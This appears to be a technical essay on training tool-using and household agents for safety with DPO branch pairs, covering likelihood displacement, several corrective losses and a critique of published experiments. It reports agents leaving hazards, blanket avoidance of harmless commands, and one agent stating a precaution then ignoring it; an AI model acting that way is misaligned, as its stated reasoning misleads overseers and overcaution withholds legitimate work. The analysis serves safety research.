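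The three-action example avoids the problem because its inner product is negative. With the logits as parameters, the inner product starts at −0.26, while ‖*g_w*‖² is 1.34 and ‖*g_l*‖² is 0.14. The log-probability of backing up therefore rises by 1.6*C*, and that of deleting falls by 0.4*C*. The log-probability of overwriting rises by 0.6*C*.

### Near-identical outputs and tool calls

Two outputs that share most of their text tend to have similar gradients, but this causes trouble only when the shared text comes after the first differing token. The terms for a shared opening cancel, as the derivation above showed. At the first differing token, DPO compares two tokens after the same history, as in the three-action example, and the chosen token gains probability.

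Suppose both outputs continue with the same token, which has a probability of 95% after the chosen action and 80% after the rejected one. Training pushes that probability up in the first context and down in the second. Each push scales with 1 − *p*, where *p* is the token's probability. This factor is 0.05 in the first context and 0.20 in the second, so the downward push is about four times as strong. Because the two contexts are similar, the downward push also lowers the token's probability in the chosen output. Yuan and colleagues prove a version of this for outputs that differ in a single token. They assume that each later shared token is at least as likely after the chosen token as after the rejected one, and that training can adjust the model's predictions directly. The chosen output loses more probability when the shared ending is longer.

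They also tested this on GPT-2 small, an early language model, which had to label statements as positive or negative. When the outputs were "Positive." and "Negative.", the chosen output became more likely. When both outputs ended in "sentiment", the chosen one became less likely, and its probability fell further when both ended in "sentiment based on my judgement". The gradients for "Positive" and "Negative" pointed in opposing directions, while those for the identical words were strongly aligned, some almost perfectly.

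When two tool calls differ in only one argument, the chosen call need not lose much probability. Suppose the chosen call is `remove(path="/tmp/cache", recursive=true)` and the rejected one is `remove(path="/home/ana", recursive=true)`. Everything before the first difference in the path cancels. The model may predict the `recursive=true` and bracket after the path almost with certainty in both cases, so 1 − *p* is tiny and the chosen call can lose little probability there. It could lose more if the model were unsure about `recursive`. Putting the differing argument last would leave only punctuation after it. A long passage of similar reasoning after the command would be a bigger risk than the similarity of the commands.

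Even when the two outputs differ only at the very end, the whole chosen output may not become more likely. The parameters that DPO adjusts to separate the endings also produce the shared opening, so the opening's probability can change even though its terms cancel in the loss.

The closest measurements come from the JSON records of Fodeh and colleagues. Across six models, standard DPO changed the score for broad labels in patients' messages by between −5.1 and +3.4 points relative to the supervised models it started from, so near-identical pairs are not always harmful. Where the score fell, the cause may have been something other than a drop in the chosen output's probability.

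### Keeping the safe action likely

The simplest remedy is a supervised warm-up. Developers first train the agent to produce the safe action, without comparing it to other actions, then run DPO with a frozen copy of that agent as the reference model. They can also keep the supervised loss during DPO as an extra term, usually called an anchor. Lee and colleagues' household agent also had a warm-up.

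Chen and Yuille (2026), in *Agentic-DPO*, use both for agents that call tools, serve customers and operate web pages. They take expert trajectories and, at each step, have the agent propose an action without carrying it out. If the proposal differs from the expert's action, the two form a branch pair. The method doesn't need the outcome of the rejected action, so the environment doesn't have to be returned to the branching step.

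On StableToolBench, a test of calling software tools, a 2-billion-parameter agent reached 90.9% accuracy with the full method. Without the warm-up it scored 0.0%, because its outputs no longer followed the required format. With the warm-up but no anchor it reached 72.5%, below the 83.4% from supervised training on the same augmented data. A second model showed the same pattern. The preference stage therefore reduced accuracy when no anchor kept the expert's action likely. Likelihood displacement would explain this, though accuracy figures alone can't confirm it.

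DPO-Positive, which Pal and colleagues proposed in *Smaug*, adds a penalty only when the chosen output has become less likely than it was under the reference model. In the form that Yuan and colleagues give, the loss for one pair is

$$-\log\sigma\Big(\beta m-\lambda\max\big[0,\ \log\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w\mid x)-\log\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x)\big]\Big)$$

While the penalty is active, the coefficient is β + λ for the push on the chosen output and still β for the push on the rejected one. In the second row of the gradient table, where both outputs fell, setting λ to half of β would make the chosen output rise by 1 and the rejected one fall by 1.5. With λ equal to β, the chosen output would rise by 3, but the rejected one would also rise by 1. Too strong a penalty can therefore make the unsafe action more likely along with the safe one. Yuan and colleagues point out this trade-off and suggest setting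 the ratio of the two coefficients to ‖*g_l*‖/‖*g_w*‖, which is 1.5 in the example and always satisfies both conditions.

The extra loss term in TAB-PO, which Fodeh and colleagues call a barrier, protects single tokens instead of the whole output:

$$\frac{\lambda}{\max(1,|G|)}\sum_{t\in G}-\log\pi_\theta(y_w^{t}\mid x,y_w^{<t})$$

Here *G* is the set of tokens in the chosen output that are still below the threshold τ, and each receives ordinary supervised training. The total log-probability of an output can rise even when an important token becomes less likely. For example, if the token for a correct label loses 1 in log-probability and the easier tokens gain 2 between them, the total rises by 1 and DPO-Positive adds no penalty.

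On a 3-billion-parameter model, DPO and DPO-Positive scored almost the same for broad labels, 74.8 and 74.9, while TAB-PO reached 80.5. Lowering τ from 0.87 to 0.25, so that the barrier protects fewer tokens, reduced TAB-PO's score to 61.6. That is well below the score for standard DPO, which has no barrier, so protection of unlikely tokens can't fully explain the differences in score. Other settings may have differed between the two comparisons.

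GAW-PO, a more recent method that Dutulescu and colleagues published in October 2026, weakens the penalty on the rejected output. It computes a gradient for each token of the rejected output and compares it with the gradient of the paired chosen output and with the average gradient over all chosen outputs. A token whose gradient aligns with either gets a smaller weight, since making that token less likely would also make the chosen output less likely. Under the method's formula, the weights range from 0.27 to 0.73, so even the most clearly wrong token gets less than its full penalty. In a pair of tool calls, the argument that differs should keep one of the higher weights, because Yuan and colleagues found opposing gradients at such tokens.

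They trained a 7-billion-parameter model on about 209,000 pairs and tested it on 11 benchmarks of mathematics, reasoning, coding and general knowledge, none of which tests safety. GAW-PO averaged 42.0, compared with 41.0 for standard DPO, though they trained DPO with a learning rate five times lower. With equal learning rates and a β of 0.002, which is small enough to let the model move far from the reference, standard DPO lost nearly all its performance, while GAW-PO averaged 47.8. Giving every rejected token the same weight of 0.489 yielded 45.7, and random weights yielded 44.5. Much of the benefit therefore came from a weaker penalty overall, and choosing which tokens to penalize less added about two points.

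The weights also stop the shared opening from cancelling when it is included in both outputs. A token in the opening has the coefficient 1 in the chosen output and *w* in the rejected one, which leaves 1 − *w*. The loss therefore trains the model to repeat the opening, between 27% and 73% as strongly as it trains the rest of the chosen output. This helps if the opening is sound, but if it already contains the dangerous step, GAW-PO makes that step more likely. Developers can avoid this by putting the opening in the input.

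### Harmful actions that no pair rejects

All these remedies support the safe action's probability, but they affect overwriting differently in the three-action example. DPO-Positive and GAW-PO have no term for overwriting, so it becomes less likely only if the safe action takes probability from it. Supervised training directly pushes down each alternative in proportion to its current probability. One supervised step of size 1 changes the logits by −0.70 for deleting, −0.20 for overwriting and +0.90 for backing up. TAB-PO's barrier does the same as long as the safe action is below the threshold.

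This effect is weaker than it sounds. After that step, the probability of overwriting is 0.22, slightly higher than before, because the probability of deleting has fallen faster. Overwriting becomes less likely only with further training. The supervised loss also treats harmful and harmless alternatives alike, so if the agent sometimes asked the user what to do with the old report, it would do that less often too.

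Chen and Yuille show that DPO can have the same effect as supervised training if the rejected actions come from the agent itself. Let π_ref be the reference model's probabilities for the possible actions in one situation and *q* the expert's. At the start of training, the average gradients with respect to the logits *z* are

$$\nabla_z\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}}=\frac{\beta}{2}\,(\pi_{\text{ref}}-q),\qquad \nabla_z\mathcal{L}_{\text{supervised}}=\pi_{\text{ref}}-q$$

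The two point in the same direction because the pushes against a model's own random outputs average out to zero, leaving only the push toward the expert's action. In the example, 70% of the pairs would reject deleting and 20% would reject overwriting. The other 10% would compare backing up with itself and have no effect.

The result holds only if the agent chooses from a finite set of actions, the trained model is still identical to the reference model, and the rejected actions are sampled at random from the reference model, independently of the expert's choice. The equality is exact only at the first step. It also applies to the average over many rejected actions in the same situation, which a dataset with one fixed rejected action per situation doesn't provide.

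The method Chen and Yuille actually use doesn't meet the last condition. They draw four proposals, drop any that match the expert's action, and reject the likeliest of the rest. They prove that at the start the average gradient is then

$$\nabla_z\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}}=\frac{\beta}{2}\,(\tilde q-\delta)$$

where *q̃* is the distribution of the rejected action and δ puts all its weight on the expert's action. A small step in logit space still makes the expert's action more likely. But an action that is never selected gets no push at all. In the example, four draws contain deleting 99% of the time, so overwriting is the rejected action in fewer than 1% of cases. The guarantee also assumes that training can adjust the logits independently. In a network with shared parameters, gradient entanglement can still pull the expert's action down, which is one reason to keep the anchor. With their settings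 of 0.5 for the anchor's weight and 0.008 for β, the supervised coefficient in the first result is 125 times the contrastive one.

Sampling new rejected actions during training partly corrects this. Chen and Yuille sample from the current agent in each of five rounds. Suppose the first round leaves the probability of deleting at 0.10, overwriting at 0.60 and backing up at 0.30. With four new draws, overwriting would be the rejected action 97% of the time, so the next round would lower the probability of the action that had gained. The 2-billion-parameter agent improved over several rounds and then began to overfit, while the 9-billion-parameter agent performed best after a single round.

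Of the methods described here, this method comes closest to handling harmful alternatives missing from the original pairs, although Chen and Yuille designed it to improve accuracy, not safety. It can reject only actions that the agent is already likely enough to propose, in situations that occur in the expert trajectories. It also counts any valid action that differs from the expert's as a mistake. To use it for safety, developers would need to judge separately whether each proposed action is harmful. Otherwise, the agent would learn to avoid both overwriting the old report and asking the user about it.

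## Why a branch pair fits both risk recognition and command avoidance

A branch pair offers two actions in the same situation, so an agent can't tell which one was chosen from the situation alone, but it can from the actions alone. If deletion is the rejected action in every pair, an agent can lower the loss just as well by deleting less often everywhere as by checking what it is about to delete. Developers can rule out this general avoidance by adding pairs in which deletion is the right choice.

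### Three parts of a score

Let *s*(*c*, *a*) be the log-probability ratio to the reference model for action *a* in context *c*. It measures how far training has raised or lowered the action's log-probability in that context, and it has three parts:

$$s(c,a)=f(c)+g(a)+k(c,a)$$

The term *f*(*c*) is the change that both actions in a pair share because they occur in the same context. The term *g*(*a*) is the change in an action that is the same in every context, and *k*(*c*, *a*) is the change that depends on the combination of context and action. This split isn't unique, since *g* could be included in *k*, so let *g* contain all of the change that is common to every context. Command avoidance is then a low *g* for the command. Teaching risk recognition requires changing *k*, because the same command must become less likely where it does harm and stay likely where it doesn't.

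The margin of a branch pair is the difference between two scores in one context:

$$m=g(a_w)-g(a_l)+k(c,a_w)-k(c,a_l)$$

The term *f* cancels. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) proves the same property for reward models, showing that adding any quantity that depends only on the prompt does not change the likelihood of the preferences. A model therefore cannot fit a branch pair using only cues in the context, such as the topic or the length of the history.

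An agent trained on pairs of separate rollouts can exploit such a cue. Suppose the cabinets are usually shut in the safe runs and open in the unsafe ones. The agent can then lower the loss by making all its usual outputs more likely in kitchens with shut cabinets and less likely in the others, without learning to prefer any safe action to an unsafe one. Branch pairs prevent this, which is their advantage over unmatched pairs. However, their loss doesn't control *f*, so both actions in a pair can become less likely together, as in likelihood displacement.

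Features of the outputs themselves don't cancel. The length of an output, its tone and the command it contains all belong to *g*.

### When the action alone is enough

If no command is rejected in one pair and chosen in another, *g* alone can satisfy every pair, because training only has to raise *g* for the chosen actions and lower it for the rejected ones. More generally, *g* is enough whenever one fixed ranking of all the actions puts each chosen action above its rejected partner. Such a ranking exists unless the preferences form a cycle, such as archiving over deleting, deleting over asking, and asking over archiving.

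Lee and colleagues' household data show how such a dataset can arise. The researchers build pairs only from steps where the agent broke a safety rule or created a hazard that remained at the end. In the fan episode, `DONE()` is the rejected action in the pair built at the end, because the tap is still running. The agent's correct `DONE()` one step later breaks no rule, so they build no pair from it. Ending the task will rarely, if ever, correct a hazard, so a general reluctance to end tasks would fit these pairs. Lee and colleagues argue that branch pairs, unlike imitation of safe runs, teach the agent where the safe behavior applies. But a pair from a dangerous situation contains no example of a situation where the precaution is unnecessary.

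Two experiments outside agent safety show what training in one direction can do. In *Same Semantics, Different Outcome* (2026), researchers gave a 7-billion-parameter model text and images that contradicted each other. They used DPO to train it on 1,834 pairs in which the factual answer was always preferred to the one supported by a misleading image. Before training, the text outweighed the image by 69 percentage points when the two came in one order, and the image outweighed the text by 68 in the other. Training slightly reduced the image's dominance but increased the text's already excessive dominance. The model moved toward the text in both orders, as expected from a change in *g*, and did not get better at weighing the two.

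The other experiment, in *Prompts Without Evidence* (2026), concerns a clinical model that often mentioned MRI findings in its explanations. In the 17,202 training pairs, the rejected answers used such language, whether or not the findings were invented. On patients from a different study, the model's F1 score, a measure of classification quality between 0 and 1, rose from 0.15 to 0.46 in one condition. In two others it fell from 0.73 to 0.50 and from 0.72 to 0.48, not far above the 0.40 expected from guessing. Training may have suppressed something useful along with the wording.

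### Deletion in two folders

Suppose a user asks an agent to clear a folder called `data` from a full disk. The agent can run `rm -r data`, which deletes the folder, or `mv data /archive`, which moves it to a storage server. The folder might hold the only copy of a clinic's records, or it might hold temporary files that a program can recreate in minutes. The agent knows which from an earlier listing of the files, and the two commands are the same in either case.

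In a branch pair from the records folder, archiving is the preferred action. Let *G* = *g*(archive) − *g*(delete), and let *K*_R be the corresponding difference in *k* for this folder. The margin is *G* + *K*_R. If training leaves *k* at zero and raises *G* to 10, the loss with β at 0.1 falls from 0.69 to 0.31, as it would if *K*_R had risen to 10 instead. A rule against deletion would also satisfy the pairs from a hundred more folders of irreplaceable files.

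Such a dataset can even favour the general rule. In a simple model with one adjustable number for *G* and a separate one for each folder's *K*, every pair updates *G*, but only one pair updates each *K*. If all these numbers start at zero, *G* accounts for 100/101 of every margin after training on 100 folders.

Now add a pair from the scratch folder that prefers deletion, because the files are worthless and would only fill up the archive. This is a reversed pair, meaning a branch pair in which an action rejected in other contexts is the chosen one because here it is harmless. Its margin is −*G* + *K*_S, where *K*_S is how much *k* favours deleting in the scratch folder. Adding the two margins gives

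$$(G+K_R)+(-G+K_S)=K_R+K_S$$

The *g* terms cancel, just as *f* cancels within each pair, so no general preference for or against deletion can make both margins positive. The table gives the loss for four possible results of training, each with changes of 10 and β at 0.1.

| What training has changed | Loss on records pair | Loss on reversed pair | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.69 | 0.69 | 1.39 |
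| Deletion less likely in both folders | 0.31 | 1.31 | 1.63 |
| Deletion less likely in the records folder only | 0.31 | 0.69 | 1.01 |
| Deletion less likely in the records folder, likelier in the scratch folder | 0.31 | 0.31 | 0.63 |

With one pair of each kind, the rule against deletion does worse than no training. With 100 records pairs and a single reversed pair, the rule still gets the reversed pair wrong, but the average loss could fall to about 0.06 even if the agent doesn't use *k*. At that point the reversed pair affects each update 100 times as much as any one of the others, so further training would eventually make the agent use the context. Developers who stop earlier may get an agent that has learned the general rule and one unexplained exception.

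A reversed pair makes the agent depend on the context, but not necessarily on the part that matters. For example, the agent could learn to delete only when the file names end in `.tmp`. If the two pairs use different commands, the agent no longer has to depend on the context. If the folders were called `scratch` and `records` and the commands contained those names, training could satisfy both pairs by raising *g* for the command that deletes `scratch` and lowering it for the one that deletes `records`. Reasoning written before the command can cause a similar problem. If the chosen output in the scratch folder begins by stating that the files are temporary, training could make that statement more likely everywhere, even when the folder holds the clinic's records.

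Outside agent safety, *Improving Context-Aware Preference Modeling for Language Models* (2024) presents a dataset of over 20,000 combinations of a prompt, a context and a preference between two answers, all written by GPT-4 Turbo. Each context is matched with another that reverses the preference between the same two answers, so a model that ignores the context can do no better than chance. In an earlier dataset with contexts, the preferred answer was usually the one people would have preferred without any context.

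### A demonstration of harmless deletion

Developers could add a demonstration instead of a reversed pair, showing the agent deleting the scratch folder, and train on it with the ordinary supervised loss. Some training sets include such demonstrations for risky tools. This is a weaker requirement because deletion only has to be likely in the scratch folder, whereas with a reversed pair, training has to make deletion more likely relative to archiving.

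Suppose the reference model chooses only between the two commands, and deletes the scratch folder 99.8% of the time and the records folder 73% of the time. The log-odds of deletion (the logarithm of the ratio between the two commands' probabilities) are about 6 and 1. If training lowers both log-odds by 4, the agent deletes the scratch folder 88% of the time and the records folder 5% of the time. The loss on the demonstration is 0.13, so training on it changes the agent little. The reversed pair has a margin of −4 and still pushes against the general rule.

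If the general shift reached 10, the agent would delete the scratch folder only 2% of the time. The demonstration's gradient would then oppose the shift more strongly than the reversed pair's, because β doesn't scale it down. But training could weaken the agent's general aversion to deletion without teaching it anything new about the two folders.

### Why the agent might learn recognition anyway

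The numbers in the last example also support an objection to the whole argument. Training changed only *g*, yet the agent now usually deletes the scratch folder and keeps the records, because the reference model already treated them differently. Models learn a good deal about risk before preference training, and a general push toward caution may be all they need. This works only if the reference model's two preferences are far enough apart and training stops in time. Here the shift has to be more than 1 and less than 6. With a shift of 0.5, the agent would still usually delete the records, and with a shift of 7, it would usually keep the scratch folder too. The objection doesn't apply to hazards that the reference model doesn't recognize.

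Training could also build on the model's existing knowledge. Suppose the network has an internal feature that is active when an action would destroy something irreplaceable. Each pair from a records folder then changes both the general preference *G* and the weight on this feature. If the feature is as strong as the signal for the command itself, each contributes 5 to a margin of 10. In the scratch folder the feature is off, but deletion still loses 5 because of *G*. If the feature is three times as strong, it supplies nine tenths of the margin, because a stronger feature increases both how much its weight changes and how much that weight affects the score. Deletion would then lose only 1 in the scratch folder. This version of the reply assumes that the network represents the risk more strongly than the command, which branch pairs from risky situations can't guarantee.

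The gradient passes through the context, which makes risk recognition possible but does not require it. Expecting recognition on this basis means assuming that using the context is easier for the network than shifting its preference by the same amount everywhere. Even models that score whole solutions don't always rely on the question. *Reward Models Identify Consistency, Not Causality* (2025) found that removing the question generally changed the scores of mathematical solutions less than removing other parts of the input.

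A third reply is that a variety of rejected commands favors risk recognition. Suppose the dataset rejects 50 different commands, each in two pairs. Training then updates each command's own weight on two pairs, and the weight on a shared feature for irreversible harm on all 100. If the updates are equally strong, the shared feature supplies 50/51 of each margin. Recognition would then be the simpler rule, since one feature replaces 50 separate prohibitions.

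But this assumes the pairs have only the harm in common. If all the rejected commands sound destructive, or all the chosen ones sound cautious, a preference for cautious-sounding commands fits the data just as well. That preference is still part of *g* because it ignores the context, and an agent that has it would keep archiving temporary files. The feature must also concern the action's effect in the situation, because a feature that only marks the situation as dangerous is part of *f* and cancels.

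### Preference training that ignored the image

In an early example from models that answer questions about images, preference training made little use of part of the input. *mDPO* (Wang, Zhou and colleagues, 2024) trained a 3-billion-parameter model on 10,000 preference pairs, each with an image, a question and two answers, then repeated the training with every image removed. On MMHalBench, which tests whether answers describe things that aren't in the picture, the model trained without images did about as well as the one trained with them, or slightly better. The text alone evidently contained enough clues to which answer was preferred.

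To make the model use the image, Wang and colleagues added comparisons with the same question and answer but two versions of the image, the original and one with a random crop of less than 20%. They also added an anchor to keep the chosen answer likely. GPT-4 graded the answers from 0 to 6, and the average was 2.11 before preference training, 2.28 after standard DPO and 2.96 with both additions. The share of answers with invented content was 58% before preference training, 56% after standard DPO and 42% with both additions. The image comparison contributed more to the higher score than the anchor did, since the score was 2.36 without the image comparison and 2.50 without the anchor. The largest gain was on questions with a false premise about the picture, where standard DPO scored 1.50 and the full method 4.17. More data didn't help standard DPO. Wang and colleagues expected that models trained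 with standard DPO could also ignore other parts of an input with several components.

Their image comparison keeps the answer fixed, so *g* cancels and *f* remains. A model could satisfy it by making every answer more likely when the image is complete. *Contamination, Prior, or Evidence?* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) avoids this by using two real tissue slides with opposite findings, such as necrosis present and necrosis absent, from patients with the same type of cancer at the same site. Each answer has to be more likely on its own slide than on the other, so a change that makes every answer more likely on one slide helps one comparison and harms the other. Adding the two margins leaves only *k*. These are the same four scores as in the folder example, but each comparison is between situations instead of between actions.

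Zhang and colleagues first tested 17 models on 129 slides and found that most gave identical answers for the whole slide, the marked lesion and a blank image. By their measure, image evidence contributed 15.29% to the performance of their own model, compared with 2.81% for the best published model. The problem persists in image models more generally, and *PEA-DPO* (2026) analyses preference-trained models that are insensitive to differences between images.

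The pairs in the first experiment closely resemble branch pairs in form, since both answers follow the same input. But the answers came from a collection written by 12 different models, so they probably differed in style as well as accuracy. One agent usually writes both outputs in a branch pair, which leaves fewer differences in style. Some may remain, because Lee and colleagues obtained the safe output by showing the agent a critic's feedback, which they then removed from the input. An agent shown such feedback may mention safety more often, whatever the situation. The comparison is also limited because the image experiment measured false descriptions, not harmful actions. It shows that the images added little to the training, but the trained model may still have used them.

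### Classifiers trained on edited text

Earlier work tried to teach text classifiers which parts of a text matter by editing those parts. Kaushik, Hovy and Lipton (2019), in *Learning the Difference that Makes a Difference with Counterfactually-Augmented Data*, paid people to turn positive film reviews into negative ones and the reverse, with no unnecessary changes, such as by replacing "3 stars out of 10" with "8 stars out of 10". A simple word-counting classifier trained on 1,707 original reviews was right about 80% of the originals but only 51% of the edited versions, which is chance level. When trained on both sets, it reached 84% on the originals and 87% on the edited versions. Words like "romantic" and "horror", which editors had no reason to change, now appeared equally often with both labels and stopped influencing the result. BERT, a pretrained language model, scored 82% on the edited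 reviews after training on the originals alone, which fits the view that pretraining gives some protection against relying on such words.

Their second task is closer to reversed pairs. The classifier labels whether a premise implies a hypothesis, contradicts it or leaves it open. For example, "A young man in front of a grill" was labeled as implying "A man is outside". An editor then replaced the grill with a chair, which left the question open. The hypothesis stayed the same while its label changed, just as `rm -r data` stays the same while the preference reverses.

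A classifier given only the hypotheses labeled 60% of the ordinary test set correctly after training on 8,300 ordinary examples. Its accuracy fell to 44% when the same number of training examples included edited ones, and to 32% when it trained only on edited examples. The last figure is slightly worse than always giving the most common label, so the hypothesis alone was no longer informative. BERT, which was given both sentences, improved from 45% to 65% on examples with edited premises and lost about four points on ordinary ones.

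Later results were less encouraging. *Counterfactually-Augmented SNLI Training Data Does Not Yield Better Generalization Than Unaugmented Data* (2020) found that counterfactual examples had no advantage over a similar amount of ordinary data, and sometimes made models less robust on difficult examples. In *An Investigation of the (In)effectiveness of Counterfactually Augmented Data*, Joshi and He (2021) suggested that classifiers learn to treat relevant features as irrelevant when nobody edits them. For example, if editors always change "eating" to "drinking", a classifier learns to look at the verb and may miss a contradiction between "two children" and "three children".

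They proved this for a linear model. With all variables on the same scale, training on edited examples gives a larger error than training on ordinary ones if the edited features account for less than about 77% of the relevant signal. In experiments, training on edits that only inserted words gave 79% accuracy on tests of the same kind. Accuracy was 55% on tests that added or removed a negation, compared with 69% after training on the same number of ordinary examples. Including more kinds of edit, with the amount of data fixed, raised accuracy on a different dataset. *NeuroCounterfactuals* (Howard, Singer and colleagues, 2022) followed this direction, using a language model to make looser, more varied edits. In some settings, these worked better than edits written by people.

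The analogy with branch pairs fails because the edited examples vary the input, while a branch pair keeps the input fixed and varies the output. The edited examples show the classifier which change in the text alters the answer. A branch pair contains only one situation, so it can't show which features of that situation make the action dangerous. The nearest equivalent to two edited examples is a branch pair plus a second pair, from an almost identical situation, with the preference reversed.

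Developers who build such sets face the problem that Joshi and He found. If they always make deletion harmless by changing the file type, the agent may learn to check only the type and overlook a recent backup, which would also make deletion harmless. An agent can also respond to pairs that favor opposite actions by doing something that neither pair mentions, whereas a classifier must give one of its fixed labels.

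## Experiments that trained agents on branch pairs

Lee and colleagues trained a household agent on 475 branch pairs. The agent then completed 9 of 32 unfamiliar tasks safely, compared with 1 before training. Much of this gain may come from the agent responding to hazards it could already recognize. A smaller study of agents under pressure to meet performance targets found no gain. In a third experiment, training on pairs of whole trajectories made agents safer but less helpful.

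### From violations to training pairs

IS-Bench, the benchmark that Lee and colleagues used, has 161 household tasks in a simulator. Of these, 110 come with safety rules that the simulator can check. Some rules apply before each action, for example that a fan must be off when the agent wipes it. Others apply at the end of the task, for example that the sink must be off. In 608 runs of the untrained agent, the vision-language model Qwen3-VL-32B, the checks found 268 unsafe actions and 585 hazards left at the end.

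For each violation, a GPT-4o critic looks at the image and the history and writes a short hint, such as to turn off the fan before wiping it. If the hazard appears only at the end, the critic also chooses the step to return to. The simulator goes back to that step, and the agent reads the hint and proposes another action. The researchers then delete the hint so that the unsafe and safe outputs follow the same input. The agent writes the safe output itself, but the hint often contains the answer, because the critic has to name the corrective command whenever a single command is enough.

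This process gave 753 pairs, or 743 after merging duplicates. A language model then checked whether the original input justified the safe action, whether the agent could carry it out and whether it removed the hazard. It accepted 675 pairs. The researchers reviewed these and kept 633. They set aside the 158 pairs from the 32 evaluation tasks, leaving 475 from 78 training tasks. The filters also caught 67 pairs in which the supposedly safe action was identical to the unsafe one.

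In 390 of the 743 candidate pairs, the danger came from an earlier action or state, so an agent would have to use the history to recognize the risk. But more than two thirds of all violations were hazards left at the end of a task, and an agent could fit those pairs just as well by learning a general reluctance to finish.

### Results on the held-out tasks

Training began with a supervised warm-up on the safe outputs, followed by DPO on the pairs. The table shows the results on the 32 evaluation tasks. A safe completion reaches the goal without breaking a rule, and safety recall is the share of safety rules that the agent satisfied.

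| Training | Completed | Completed safely | Safety recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 21 (0.656) | 1 (0.031) | 0.273 |
| Supervised, safe outputs only | 19 (0.594) | 7 (0.219) | 0.422 |
| DPO on whole trajectories | 21 (0.656) | 0 (0.000) | 0.256 |
| Same, both runs successful | 19 (0.594) | 0 (0.000) | 0.333 |
| DPO on branch pairs, no warm-up | 21 (0.656) | 8 (0.250) | 0.488 |
| Supervised warm-up, then branch pairs | 19 (0.594) | 9 (0.281) | 0.467 |

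Supervised training alone accounts for six of the eight additional safe completions. The agent never sees the unsafe action during this training, which means much of the improvement doesn't require comparing two actions. DPO on branch pairs also works without the supervised warm-up, and the agent then completed as many tasks as before training. It completed two fewer only when training included the warm-up.

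Training on whole-trajectory pairs produced no safe completions, although the dataset was the same size as the branch-pair dataset and came from the same agent's runs. Lee and colleagues attribute this to agents staying safe by avoiding progress on the task. The results on these 32 tasks don't fit that explanation well, because the agent trained on whole trajectories mostly kept doing the tasks unsafely. It completed as many tasks as the untrained agent and satisfied slightly fewer safety rules.

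The fully trained agent failed to finish 13 tasks and finished 10 unsafely, nine of them with a hazard remaining at the end. If training had taught the agent a strong general reluctance to issue `DONE()`, it should have stopped too early less often. The agent evidently had not learned to check reliably for open cabinets or running appliances either.

The evaluation tasks were new, so the agent can't have memorized them, but they involved the same commands and kinds of hazard as the training tasks. A habit such as closing appliances before finishing would help on both, even if the agent didn't understand why an open door was dangerous.

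### One seed and the best checkpoint

Each version of the training ran once, with a single random seed. Nine safe completions in 32 tasks are compatible with a true rate of about 16% to 45%, so the difference between 7 and 9 could easily be due to chance.

Lee and colleagues also used the same 32 tasks to choose the checkpoint, the saved version of the model that they report. For the two-stage method they evaluated seven checkpoints, and the first was the best:

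| DPO steps after warm-up | 30 | 50 | 70 | 90 | 110 | 130 | 150 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Completed safely | 0.281 | 0.161 | 0.138 | 0.100 | 0.138 | 0.100 | 0.034 |
| Completed | 0.594 | 0.581 | 0.552 | 0.633 | 0.517 | 0.433 | 0.310 |

Picking the highest of seven noisy results exaggerates the agent's performance. The researchers applied the same procedure to every method, so the comparison between methods is more reliable than the absolute figures. Still, at every later checkpoint the two-stage agent had a lower rate than the best supervised one.

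The reported settings used eight pairs per update, so by step 30 the DPO stage had covered about half the dataset once. An effect after so little training suggests that the agent was drawing on something it already knew, though it could have learned a simple shift toward cautious commands just as quickly. Safety and task completion both declined later. Either likelihood displacement or general damage from training too long on a small dataset could be the cause, but the researchers don't report the probabilities of the chosen outputs, which would help show whether displacement occurred.

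### Changing the loss or keeping the hint

To see whether the result depended on DPO, Lee and colleagues also trained on the branch pairs with APO-zero. This related loss separately raises the chosen output's probability relative to the reference model and lowers the rejected output's, while DPO trains only the difference between the two. Without the supervised warm-up, APO-zero gave a safe completion rate of 0.219 on the 32 tasks and a safety recall of 0.511, the highest of any trained agent. With the warm-up, the rates were 0.125 and 0.405. The pairs are therefore useful for training with more than one loss. Since APO-zero can also lower a command's probability in every context, this result doesn't show whether the agent learned to recognize risky actions or just to avoid certain commands.

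In a more informative test, the researchers kept the critic's hint in the training input and changed nothing else in the data. They evaluated all the agents without hints.

| Training | Completed safely, hint removed | Completed safely, hint kept | Recall, hint removed | Recall, hint kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised only | 0.219 | 0.000 | 0.422 | 0.270 |
| Branch pairs only | 0.250 | 0.133 | 0.488 | 0.409 |
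| Both stages | 0.281 | 0.138 | 0.467 | 0.425 |

Supervised training did not change the agent's safety recall when the hint was kept. Training on branch pairs still helped, but it produced about half as many safe completions as it did without the hint.

If training had only made certain commands less likely in every situation, the effect should have survived the removal of the hint. Its loss suggests that much of what these agents learned depended on the context, but they seem to have relied on the critic's sentence instead of the hazard. Training on branch pairs can therefore make an action depend on the wrong part of its context, much as an agent might learn to check file names instead of the files' value.

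Another explanation for part of the drop is that training had less to change when the input included the hint. The hint had already led the agent to propose the safe action when the researchers built the pair, so that action was presumably quite likely before training. An evaluation with hints could help separate the explanations, but Lee and colleagues report none.

The paper also includes examples from the hint-trained agent. In the fan scene, the agent wipes the fan while it is running, and in another task it puts away a bottle of cleaner without closing the cabinet. The agent's reasoning for the fan scene, printed separately, mentions guidance to turn the fan off, although the input no longer contains any. If the reasoning and the wipe come from the same run, the agent stated the precaution and then ignored it, so an agent's correct explanation of a danger is weak evidence that it will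 act on it.

### Extra objects and substituted targets

Lee and colleagues built two further test sets to check whether the agent relied on familiar tasks and objects. ObjectShift adds one object to the scene without changing the goal or the safety rules. TaskShift replaces the task's target object with one from a category not targeted in any original task. For example, a task about putting a peach on a dirty plate could become one about another food. Each table cell gives the share of tasks completed, the share completed safely and the safety recall, in that order.

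| Training | ObjectShift | TaskShift |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.899 / 0.051 / 0.243 | 0.803 / 0.048 / 0.295 |
| Supervised only | 0.714 / 0.347 / 0.390 | 0.755 / 0.434 / 0.689 |
| DPO on whole trajectories | 0.613 / 0.118 / 0.245 | 0.748 / 0.075 / 0.253 |
| APO-zero, no warm-up | 0.796 / 0.306 / 0.562 | 0.870 / 0.391 / 0.632 |
| Warm-up, then branch pairs | 0.819 / 0.355 / 0.589 | 0.694 / 0.469 / 0.795 |

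The trained agent safely completed seven to ten times as many tasks as the untrained one, but its overall completion rate was 8 percentage points lower on ObjectShift and 11 points lower on TaskShift.

Neither test requires the agent to work out a new danger. In TaskShift, the sequence of actions and the safety rules stay the same, so an agent that had memorized "wipe the plate, then put the food on it" would also pass. In ObjectShift, the added object is sometimes hazardous, such as a carving knife or a power strip, but the rules don't change to include it, so an agent that ignored it would not be penalized.

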